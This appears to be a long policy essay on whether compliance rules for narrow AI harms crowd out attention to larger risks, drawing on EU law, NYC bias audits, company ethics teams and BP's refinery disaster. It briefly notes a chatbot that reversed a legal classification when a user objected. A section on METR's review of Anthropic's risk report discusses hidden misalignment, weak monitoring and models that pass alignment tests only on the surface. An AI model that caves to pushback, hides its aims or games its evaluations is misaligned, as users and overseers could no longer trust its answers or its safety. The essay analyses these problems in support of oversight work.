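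This was the Council's first citywide hearing on AI with representatives of the big technology companies, and it came nearly five years after the Council passed Local Law 144. ChatGPT did not exist when the law passed, and warnings from inside AI companies became much more prominent in 2026. These are simpler explanations for the timing than the possibility that the law delayed the hearing by making councillors think they had already acted, but they don't rule out some delay. A comparison with the councils of other large American cities that have no audit law would be a better test.

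The debate over the new bills shows how opponents can use an existing law to resist a new one. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, set out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, to ten bills before the Council. One was that New York State had recently passed the RAISE Act, so the Council should consider whether the city needed the bills. The RAISE Act deals with the most capable AI models, so the law that the lobbyist cited against further regulation was about large risks, not bias audits.

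## Compliance rules written for systemic and catastrophic risks

New York's law deals with one narrow harm. Critics call compliance measures insufficient, but defenders can reply that lawmakers could write the same kind of rule for elections or catastrophic accidents. The EU has done so in two laws, and six American AI companies made similar promises in 2026, so there is now some evidence on how well this approach works.

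EU law calls these larger dangers "systemic risks". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces the term to banking, where it means the danger that one failure sets off others until the financial system breaks down. The EU's technology laws use it differently. The Digital Services Act lists kinds of systemic risk without defining the term, and the AI Act limits it to risks from the most advanced models.

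### The yearly cycle under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Once a year, each of these companies must assess four kinds of risk:

- The spread of illegal content.
- Harm to fundamental rights, such as free expression.
- Harm to elections, public debate and public security.
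- Harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The company must examine how its own recommender systems, moderation and advertising contribute to these risks, and take measures to reduce them. It chooses and pays an outside firm to audit its compliance every year. If the auditor finds failings, the company must correct them and report on how it did so. The company publishes its assessment and the audit report. The European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

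Like a bias audit, this process does not depend on an injured person going to court. But according to *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026), the Act leaves open how to assess harm to fundamental rights, which rights to put first, and which indicators count as credible evidence. The Commission's separate rules for auditors require them to justify their sample sizes, for instance, but there are no shared standards for the tests themselves.

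Suppose users post 1,000 false claims about the date of an election, and the posts receive 2.5 million views in total. The platform removes 950 of them, but the other 50 account for 2 million of the views. The platform could truthfully report either that it removed 95% of the false posts or that 80% of the views went to posts it never removed. The Act does not specify which figure an assessment should use, and an auditor could reasonably accept either.

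### The first published reports

*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 first-round reports, some by platforms and some by their auditors. It focused on sampling, because nobody can check every post by hand, and found large differences in method. Wagner, who described ethics as an escape from regulation, co-wrote both this study and the 2026 one.

Snapchat gave the fullest account. It checks a random sample of content every day and estimates how much of it breaks the rules, with a 5% margin of error. YouTube also estimates a rate from random samples that people review, but doesn't report their size. TikTok looked at popular videos and major events to find election misinformation. This is a sensible way to search for a known risk, but it cannot show how common violations are overall. Meta mentioned "continuous testing" without explaining it.

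The audit firms also used different sampling methods. EY, which audited several of the platforms, typically tested 25 cases of anything that had happened more than 250 times, and at least 15 more if it found a problem. If a platform handles 5% of cases wrongly, a random sample of 25 has a 28% chance of containing no wrong ones (0.95²⁵). If it handles 1% wrongly, the chance is 78%. Such a sample may be enough to check that staff follow a procedure, but it will often miss a failure that affects one case in a hundred, and on a large platform such a failure can affect many people. KPMG took larger samples where it saw more risk, but described its methods in less detail. Deloitte combined statistical sampling with its auditors' judgement and did not explain when it used each. Two platforms with the same record could therefore receive different verdicts from different firms.

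Shared sampling standards would make the reports easier to compare, but would not show whether a platform had affected an election. A sample can show how many posts break the rules but not the combined effect of lawful posts, the gap that Sweden's National Board of Trade identified.

### Election risks on paper and in the logs

The European Parliament elections of 6–9 June 2024 were the first major test of the new rules. Large platforms must report their moderation decisions in the EU to a public database, which researchers can compare with the companies' risk reports. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.58 billion decisions by the eight largest social media platforms from March to October 2024, or more than 6 million a day.

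In their risk reports, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube described the most measures to protect the elections. Pinterest and LinkedIn described fewer, saying that people do not use them for politics. But the logs contained no meaningful sign that any of the eight platforms had changed its moderation around the elections.

Tessa and colleagues offer two explanations. The platforms may have done little, or the database may record decisions in a way that hides what they did. Some platforms also had less reason to change anything in June because they already restricted political content all year. The study therefore shows that outsiders still can't confirm the risk reports, even with more than a billion records, but it doesn't show that the reports were false.

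The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 over illegal content and threats to public debate and elections, and later against TikTok over election risks. X's €120 million fine was for other breaches, namely misleading "verified" badges and shortcomings in its public archive of advertisements and in researchers' access to data. These breaches are easier to prove than an inadequate risk assessment. An official can check whether advertisements are missing from the archive, but there is no agreed method for judging an assessment of election risks.

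### Two tracks in the AI Act

The AI Act has one set of duties for high-risk uses, such as sorting CVs, and another for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Among general-purpose models, only those that pose systemic risk face the strictest duties. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

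| | Listed high-risk uses | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| **What the provider must do** | Manage risks to health, safety and rights in the intended use, control data quality, keep records and allow for human oversight | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure |
| **Who assesses** | Usually the provider | The provider, supervised by the Commission |
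| **What gives a presumption of compliance** | Official harmonised standards | The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice |
| **When the duties apply** | From 2 December 2027 | Since 2 August 2025 |

The rules for listed uses were originally due to apply a year after those for models, but the postponement has lengthened the gap to 28 months. For now, the Act's duties on large risks apply and most of its duties on narrow ones do not, the reverse of what critics of compliance measures would predict. Legislators postponed the rules partly because technical standards were lacking, so the delay is not evidence that large risks displaced narrow ones. Enforcement of the duties on models is also recent, because the Act as adopted did not allow the Commission to fine model providers before 2 August 2026.

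The Act defines systemic risk narrowly. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the products that companies build on a model. After considering several readings of "specific", Hacker and colleagues conclude, with regret, that a risk qualifies only if the most advanced models make it significantly worse than less advanced ones do.

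Suppose an older model and the newest one are both 10% less likely to recommend a woman for a job than an equally qualified man. On this reading, the bias isn't a systemic risk, even if half of Europe's employers use the newest model, because the older model is just as biased. But if the newest model raises an amateur's chance of making a dangerous pathogen from 1% to 3%, that can be a systemic risk, because the older model gives less help.

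This test makes sense if the purpose is to watch for new dangers, but it excludes severe harm from ordinary models. Hacker and colleagues give the example of software that produces fake nude images of real people and does not need an advanced model. They accept that legislators may have good reasons to regulate only some providers, such as sparing small companies the cost, but they object that the Act presents this choice as if only the most advanced models could cause systemic harm.

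### The dispute over the Code of Practice

Experts drafted the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but providers that follow the Code benefit from the presumption in the table. During the drafting, some participants wanted the Code to concentrate on extreme dangers, while others wanted equal attention to risks such as discrimination, which may be more likely to occur soon and to affect vulnerable people. Including these risks on equal terms would have made it harder for providers to predict their costs.

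The result was a compromise. The Code's appendix lists five broad types of systemic risk, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. It separately names four "specified" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. This second list almost entirely omits fundamental rights, although manipulation touches on them. Providers must also look for other risks within the broad types, so they could still identify discrimination as a risk. Hacker and colleagues doubt that this will happen in practice and call the omission a significant gap.

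Here catastrophic risks seem to have displaced discrimination, the reverse of the usual complaint. The case for displacement is stronger than most because two groups wanted priority in the same document and one largely got it. A provider's safety staff are also more likely to work on risks that the Code names than on ones they would have to identify themselves.

Still, discrimination might have been left off the list even if catastrophic risks had not competed with it. The Act's definition already makes it harder to include risks that older models share, and providers had a financial reason to resist open-ended duties on fundamental rights. Without the four specified risks, the code might simply have been shorter. The drafters could also assume that other rules covered discrimination, including the Act's own rules on hiring software, the Digital Services Act and ordinary equality law.

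Since 2025 it has become less safe to assume that other rules would deal with discrimination, because legislators have postponed the rules on hiring software. Those rules also concern individual uses rather than a model that thousands of products share. If such a model is biased, the same bias can appear in hiring, lending and content moderation at once, which Hacker and colleagues would count as a systemic risk. Describing the dispute simply as one between large risks and narrow ones is therefore misleading, since discrimination that is a narrow harm at a single employer could be a societal harm when it comes from a model that much of the economy relies on.

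### Compliance checkers

Small companies that can't afford a lawyer can use free online "compliance checkers", which are advertised as working out what the AI Act requires of them. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of these tools, including one from the European Commission. The most popular had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

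Most of the checkers are reasonably good at putting a system into a legal category. Ten of the 12 cover the Act's banned practices and ten cover its high-risk classification, but only four or five cover each of the continuing duties for high-risk systems, such as data quality, record-keeping and cybersecurity. Similarly, nine address whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, but only six cover the special duties that follow if it does. A short questionnaire can establish what a system is for, but it can't easily establish whether a company's security works, because that requires evidence from inside the company.

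Tao and colleagues also ran six invented cases through eight of the checkers. One checker's reports averaged 46 words and another's averaged 1,023. About 65% of the sentences contained a hedge such as "may". Some hedging is appropriate because how the law applies often depends on facts the tool doesn't have, but the reports seldom specified which missing fact would settle the question. In a separate test, a chatbot classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected.

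The study warns that relying on such tools may create a "false sense of compliance". This is a plausible version of the false-security argument, but the study didn't test it by examining what users believed or did afterwards. Developers of the largest models have their own lawyers and are unlikely to depend on a free questionnaire. The tools are more likely to affect narrow harms, by leaving a small company with the correct label for its product but little idea of what to do next.

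### Voluntary commitments by frontier developers

Developers of the most capable AI models are sometimes called "frontier" developers. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. According to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

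The accord had no deadlines, but the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some in early December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

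An auditor may therefore start work a month before the company has standards to audit against. The company sets those standards itself, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The deadlines that do exist require people, documents and meetings, but don't set a level of risk above which a company must stop. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms of the accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

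The accord is a mixed case under Floridi's test for declarations that replace enforcement. It has identifiable signatories and, since December, dates by which outsiders can check whether they have acted. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the task force has also told AI companies to report incidents. There is no fixed timetable for a binding successor, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into regulation. If it does, the voluntary accord will have been a step toward binding law. Congress or the states could also drop stricter bills because the accord exists, which is the kind of outcome critics of ethics washing fear.

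There is some reason to watch who signs, given the finding that voluntary programmes weaken demand for regulation most when a whole industry joins. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six, but many voters may still see companies like OpenAI and Google as the whole AI industry.

The November 2026 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has a different mix of signatories: six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The criticism in the headline also applies to the White House Accord, though it at least has dates.

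### An outside review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already publishes assessments of catastrophic risk and lets outsiders review them. These reviews give an idea of what auditors under the accord might find. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) examines the risk that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, causes a catastrophe. The report makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

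In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk from the models in use in July was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

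A reviewer can accept a company's conclusion that a risk is low and reject most of the case for it. Suppose a company puts the chance that its model is capable of causing a catastrophe at 0.1%, the chance that a capable model would try at 5%, and the chance that safeguards would then fail at 10%. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.0005%. A reviewer who accepts only the first figure has to allow for a risk of up to 0.1%. Both might call the risk low, but the reviewer's upper limit is 200 times the company's estimate. That upper limit also depends entirely on the model's limited capabilities, so it will rise as the company builds more capable models.

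METR agreed that the risk was low, but it also found that the reason for the low risk may not last, which is more useful for a regulator to know. A pass-or-fail audit would have recorded only the agreement. METR could report the second finding because its review was a written argument rather than a verdict against a fixed standard.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

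Earlier in the year, METR had reached a similar verdict on a different danger, automated research and development. Anthropic argued in its February report that the catastrophic risk from its models doing this was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR had much more access to internal data for the August report and agreed that catastrophic risk was low. However, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

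Reviewers were given more access, but more of what they saw was kept secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable if faster progress is a danger, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgement because they can't check the evidence.

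Ajeya Cotra thinks people are discussing audits before the science can support them. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. It is also hard to tell whether a model that does well on alignment tests is safe or has only learned in training to do well on them. Platform auditors have a similar problem with elections. New York's hiring auditors have the opposite problem, because the impact ratio is easy to calculate but leaves out much of what matters.

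### Official attention and its limits

These rules have probably increased official attention to large risks. The Digital Services Act made the biggest platforms publish assessments of their effects on elections, and the European Commission opened cases about those effects. The AI Act gives the developers of the most capable models a legal duty to assess systemic risks. Even a poor report can be useful if it gives outsiders something to check. Tessa and colleagues could compare platforms' election promises with their moderation records only because the law required both.

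The same rules may narrow what counts as a large risk to what a company can document about its own product. Anthropic's report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, but not mass unemployment or misinformation. This is understandable, because a developer can test whether its model helps people make a weapon, while the number of jobs lost to AI depends on thousands of employers and on competing products. Hacker and colleagues cite critics who think systemic-risk duties could become "risk theatre", in which paperwork gives an appearance of control while it remains unclear which risks anyone must address.

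Narrow reports crowd out attention to the risks they omit only if officials would otherwise have given those risks more attention. None of the studies of these laws tracked regulators' staff or budgets, which could show whether that happened.

Risks that arise between companies are the hardest to fit into such reports. Hacker and colleagues distinguish failures of one widely used model from failures of several similar models, such as those trained on similar data. Each provider could assess its own model honestly and still miss the second kind, much as each employer that used pymetrics could pass an audit even though all of them rejected some of the same applicants.

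Other risks arise when a company builds a model into a platform. In a recent case, the chatbot Grok, which is built into X, produced sexualised images of people without their consent, and these spread on the platform. The AI Act presumes that a model built into a very large platform meets the Act's duties on systemic risk if the platform complies with the Digital Services Act, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Hacker and colleagues think this can work only if the assessment covers how the model and the platform make each other's risks worse. They propose a combined assessment under both laws. This would suit a company like X, which can examine both the chatbot and the feed. For similar models from competing developers, a regulator would have to do the assessment itself or make the companies share their data.

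## Case reports from an EU expert group, company ethics teams and an oil company

Laws and published risk assessments seldom show what an organisation would otherwise have done with its time. Its members may know, because they saw which project lost its staff or which paragraph a colleague deleted. Case reports record what these insiders saw, so they can show displacement that surveys miss, though the insiders have often taken sides.

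### Procedures that satisfy outsiders

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt visible procedures to look legitimate to outsiders but keep their everyday work separate, which they called "decoupling". Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, give the example of a head teacher who introduces a policy to improve teaching but is rarely in the classrooms where teachers would have to follow it.

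Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell later pointed out that an organisation can also follow its policy faithfully and still achieve little, because the policy is only loosely connected to its goal. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is prone to this problem because its results are hard to measure. For example, an employer could publish a proper bias audit every year and go on discriminating.

Lauren Edelman extended the idea to law. US anti-discrimination law left much undefined, so employers worked out for themselves what compliance meant and set up procedures that looked fair. Courts then began to accept those procedures as evidence of compliance. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports that the legal scholar Ari Waldman has found the same pattern in privacy law. Judges first mention a company's procedures, then treat them as relevant, and may finally defer to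 them.

Suppose an employer's grievance office hears 100 complaints of discrimination a year and upholds two, although 20 are justified. The office has failed 18 people, and if a court accepts the office as proof of the employer's good faith, they will also find it harder to win a lawsuit. An empty procedure crowds out something better only when a judge, regulator or customer accepts it as a substitute.

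### How the EU guidelines lost their red lines

In 2018 the European Commission asked 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI and to recommend how the EU should regulate and invest in it. In *No red lines*, an article published in English by the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Klöver and Fanta describe how the experts wrote the guidelines. They count 26 members from companies and industry associations, and four experts in ethics.

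One of the four, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, told them that he and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando had the job of defining "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops they proposed a list that included research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are. Industry representatives then successfully pressed the group to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC also blamed industry, in particular the head of the association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment.

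The published guidelines refer instead to "concerns" and to "tensions" between principles, which organisations should weigh up and document. The group thus replaced prohibitions with a procedure, which is close to what critics of compliance measures fear, although prohibitions in voluntary guidelines would have had no legal force either.

The group also dropped a section on long-term risks, but its main opponents were academics. Metzinger and others had written about AI systems that might escape human control, become conscious or develop a morality of their own. Metzinger considered this very unlikely but did not think the guidelines should ignore it. Klöver and Fanta report that Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if these concerns stayed in. Only a footnote remained, on superintelligence and artificial consciousness, which some members saw as possible long-term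 risks and many others thought unrealistic. Häggström (2019) adds in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that the group did not use some text he and Metzinger had prepared towards the end of the process.

Dignum and Floridi disagreed with Metzinger about whether the dangers were realistic, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they wanted to use the space for bias or privacy. This deletion is therefore poor evidence that narrow harms crowd out large ones. The group also kept some wider concerns. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists well-being among the seven requirements in the final guidelines, along with fairness and privacy.

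The main witnesses all lost arguments within the group or sympathised with those who did. Metzinger also wanted the debate to move to universities. In slides for the European Parliament in March 2019, he proposed spending 12.5% of "the investment" on a European ethics hub and a network of universities. His account may still be true, but an industry member might have described the same meetings differently, for instance by arguing that bans belonged in the group's advice on legislation.

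### Whether the guidelines delayed the law

Metzinger accused industry of ethics washing, which he defines in his slides as cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. In a newspaper article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he calls the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject.

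The group's own timetable is the best evidence of delay. In November 2018 the group suspended its discussion of laws because it feared the guidelines would not be ready in time. The same experts handled both tasks in a limited number of meetings, so work on a voluntary document directly displaced work on binding rules. According to the slides, the recommendations were due back on the agenda on 18–19 March 2019, about four months after the suspension. In April, Klöver and Fanta described the work as still on hold.

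The group published its recommendations in June 2019, as planned, so the interruption does not seem to have delayed them. They called for a ban on using AI to score individuals on a mass scale, one of the uses on Metzinger's list. More discussion might have produced stronger recommendations, but the group did return to at least one red line within months.

The guidelines did not replace regulation, since the EU proposed the AI Act in April 2021 (*AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act*, 2025). It is also unclear whether they delayed the Act. Metzinger himself wrote in April 2019 that, realistically, only the new Commission due to start work after that summer could set convincing red lines. Earlier advice would have reached a Commission about to leave office.

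The Act bans social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. It requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It does not cover military uses. Legislators returned to long-term risks in the duties on systemic risk, which they added after ChatGPT changed the debate. Several of the guidelines' requirements, such as human oversight and transparency, also became legal duties, so the voluntary guidelines may have helped officials write the Act.

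### Nine days of Google's advisory council

Google announced an advisory council on 26 March 2019 to consider questions such as facial recognition and fairness. The members were unpaid and would have met four times a year to give non-binding advice. Employees and outsiders objected to the choice of members, and Google dissolved the council after nine days.

The three tests of a powerful ethics office described earlier come from a theory of organisations that David Hickson and four colleagues published in 1971. The tests are whether the office handles important uncertainties, is hard to replace, and is central to other departments' work.

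The council would have discussed important uncertainties, such as how a new product might affect the public, but it could not have settled any of them. To pass the first test, it would have needed some influence on decisions, such as a say in whether Google released a product. It might have done better on the second test, because few engineers are trained in philosophy, although Google could have hired consultants who are. It clearly failed the third, since no product team had to wait for its approval and Google carried on without it.

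Google's council closed before it started work, so the closure alone is weak evidence that it lacked power. Even a council with a veto would have been easy to remove at that stage. The council's design is stronger evidence, because it gave the council no role in any decision. There is also little sign that the council crowded out anything else. It took up hardly any of its members' time, and the episode became a standard example of ethics washing, so it probably drew more attention to Google's conduct than it diverted.

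An ethics office is more likely to pass these tests when customers, investors or valuable employees insist on ethical standards, or when the law requires them. If a company cannot sell a product without a legal assessment, it is hard to ignore the person who completes that assessment. Interviews with ethics staff suggest that legal duties have this effect, but the interviews also reveal a drawback.

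### Launch dates and performance targets

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. They contacted more than 150, but many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated or free to talk.

They described companies organised around product launches. Colleagues usually liked the idea of ethics work but resisted it if it threatened a launch date. Promotions depended on targets such as revenue and monthly users, and an ethics worker could rarely prove how much harm a change had prevented. One intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged had to look for evidence linking the platform to real-world harm. The evidence had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the product alone than by slowing it down, and the intern never saw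 any that did.

Frequent reorganisations made the work harder, because ethics staff had little authority and relied on personal contacts. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of an ethics or responsible AI team at their company.

Engineers who received tools for measuring fairness tended to ask what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer. A legal threshold would have supplied one, but some engineers might have stopped thinking about fairness once they reached it. Interviewees similarly doubted that a checklist would correct a product by itself, but thought it could alert expert reviewers, who would then discuss the product with the team.

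### Legal duties as leverage

Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight companies in the US. By the time of the interviews in 2023, some of these companies required products to pass a formal review before release, but ethics staff still seldom made the final decision. One of them, who had three months to examine an important product before its launch, was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

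The most effective way to change a product was to cite the law. One interviewee said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement would override any amount of opposition from executives. Existing and expected laws had led some companies to set up whole teams to document their models or deliver advertisements more fairly. A compliance duty can therefore give an otherwise weak office some of the power that Google's council lacked.

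Three interviewees said their teams' goals had shifted towards legal compliance, which left too few people for other work, such as making systems explainable and giving users more control. One felt that the team now served the company and the regulators instead of the people who would use its products. This is some of the most direct testimony that compliance crowds out other ethics work.

However, the work that lost staff in these cases was not about elections, unemployment or catastrophe. One engineer wanted to promote local content that would encourage people to take part in civic life. The product team was sceptical because the project would barely have affected its targets, not because of compliance. Product teams gave staff who worked on misinformation more freedom during elections and periods of unrest, and one measure from such a period grew into a broader project on sensitive content.

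It is also uncertain what the ethics teams would have done without compliance work. Suppose a new law moves six of a company's ten ethics staff to compliance, leaving four for broader questions. The law has taken six people away from those questions if the company would otherwise have kept all ten working on them, but it has added one if the company would otherwise have cut the team to three to save money. Such cuts are realistic, because several interviewees had lost their jobs by the time Ahlawat and colleagues spoke to them, or lost them soon afterwards.

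### Evidence from later studies

The pattern extends beyond these two groups of interviewees. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. More than 120 mention that companies give ethics work a lower priority than other AI development. Several report that staff cite regulation to win money and support, and that companies sometimes invest before a law takes effect. Four surveys in the review compared how important practitioners considered different issues, and privacy came first in all four. Deng and colleagues link this to the strength of existing privacy law.

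Companies therefore seem to focus on what the law requires. *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion after finding that four AI companies' documents focus more on mandated aspects of responsibility than on others, such as accountability and explainability. If so, a law limited to bias will probably lead companies to focus on bias, but they should give systemic risk some attention if a law covers it.

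Deng and colleagues warn that companies can respond to vague rules with "symbolic compliance", in which they create committees and documents without changing their products. Five of the nine researchers work at Microsoft, so they may know the industry well but are not fully independent of it. Their review covers 106 interview studies and only two controlled experiments, which makes it much better evidence of what practitioners report than of what causes it. They also found little research on generative AI or on the companies that build the most capable models, where neglect of catastrophic risks would matter most.

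*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a 90-minute workshop at an AI startup in November 2025, in which eight staff members, mostly engineers and developers, placed 14 requirements drawn from the AI Act on a chart of impact against effort. They welcomed the duty to keep logs because logs would also help them trace errors that customers reported. But they placed formal risk management among the low-impact, high-effort tasks. They already looked for risks while testing and reviewing code, and thought the formal process mainly served auditors.

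This is a small example of how a procedure can become symbolic. Risk management is the part of the Act most likely to make a company consider unfamiliar dangers, and the people who would have to carry it out expected to learn little from it. After the workshop, seven of the eight agreed that governance competed with product quality for time and resources. As in most of the interviews, governance competed mainly with product development, so any time this startup saved on compliance would probably have gone into the product rather than into work on large societal risks.

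Professionals interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) said that responsibility for AI governance was unclear and that some companies relied on other firms' claims of compliance, which often nobody had verified. In such companies, a certificate can create a false sense of security even if the public has never heard of it.

### What BP learned from its injury rates

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The Baker Panel reported in January 2007 that BP had made real progress on personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls and vehicle crashes. It had not given the same emphasis to process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. BP had mistakenly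 taken its falling personal injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable. According to the panel, this reliance on injury data and a poor understanding of process safety created "a false sense of confidence".

The mistake is easy to make because the injury rate gives managers frequent feedback about minor accidents and almost none about major ones. Suppose a refinery cuts its minor injuries from 60 to 30 a year while its equipment deteriorates, raising the chance of a major explosion from 1% to 5% a year. It would still have a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of going five years without an explosion, and its injury figures would look excellent the whole time. Managers would get better warning of an explosion by counting overdue inspections and small leaks.

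The BP case matches the crowding-out claim more closely than the other reports do. BP measured a narrow harm, reduced it, and became less alert to a larger danger. But the panel did not establish that BP would have taken better care of its equipment if it had focused less on falls. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion itself, also blamed cost-cutting and pressure to keep up production. Managers under that pressure might have neglected maintenance regardless of the injury rate.

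The case also came to light only because a refinery exploded. If 60 of 100 refineries had excellent injury records, and 5% of refineries exploded whatever their record, investigators would study five disasters, three of them at refineries with excellent records. They might well find false confidence at all three, although the injury record made no difference to the risk. They could discover this only by comparing the refineries that exploded with those that did not.

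### How far the comparison extends to AI

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply lessons from industrial disasters to AI. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model separates two categories.) They argue that a model must do well on tests of fairness or robustness, but that good results do not show the whole system is safe, because accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. One of their examples is Boeing, which told regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX had performed well in a military aircraft. The subsystem behaved differently in the MAX, pilots did not know about the differences, and fatal crashes followed.

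Their main AI example is a model that American healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care. The model used past spending as a measure of how ill people were. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers had been concerned about bias and still missed this. The poor measure concealed a narrow harm, whereas BP's measure was accurate but reflected little of the larger danger.

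Kroll and colleagues do not use these lessons to support work on AI catastrophe. They reject the idea of AI as a disaster risk in itself, and object that such ideas draw attention away from risks in real systems. Still, their point about components also applies to developers of the most capable models. If a developer reduced the share of a chatbot's answers that are offensive from 2% to 0.2%, that would be an improvement, but it would not be evidence about whether the model would pursue hidden aims if it had the chance. A manager who groups both problems under "safety" could make BP's mistake.

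The comparison with BP is much weaker for a bias audit at an ordinary employer. BP was responsible for preventing both kinds of accident at its refineries, and the same managers could have moved money from one to the other. An employer that checks its hiring software has no responsibility for elections or for the control of advanced AI, and is unlikely to treat the audit as evidence about either. This fits the carbon tax experiments, in which an easy policy reduced support for the tax only if it dealt with the same problem.

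BP could also have used methods from an established branch of engineering to monitor the dangers it overlooked, and the Baker Panel told the company to start using suitable indicators. An AI developer that noticed the same mistake would have a harder task because, as Cotra argues, the methods for measuring misalignment are still unsettled.
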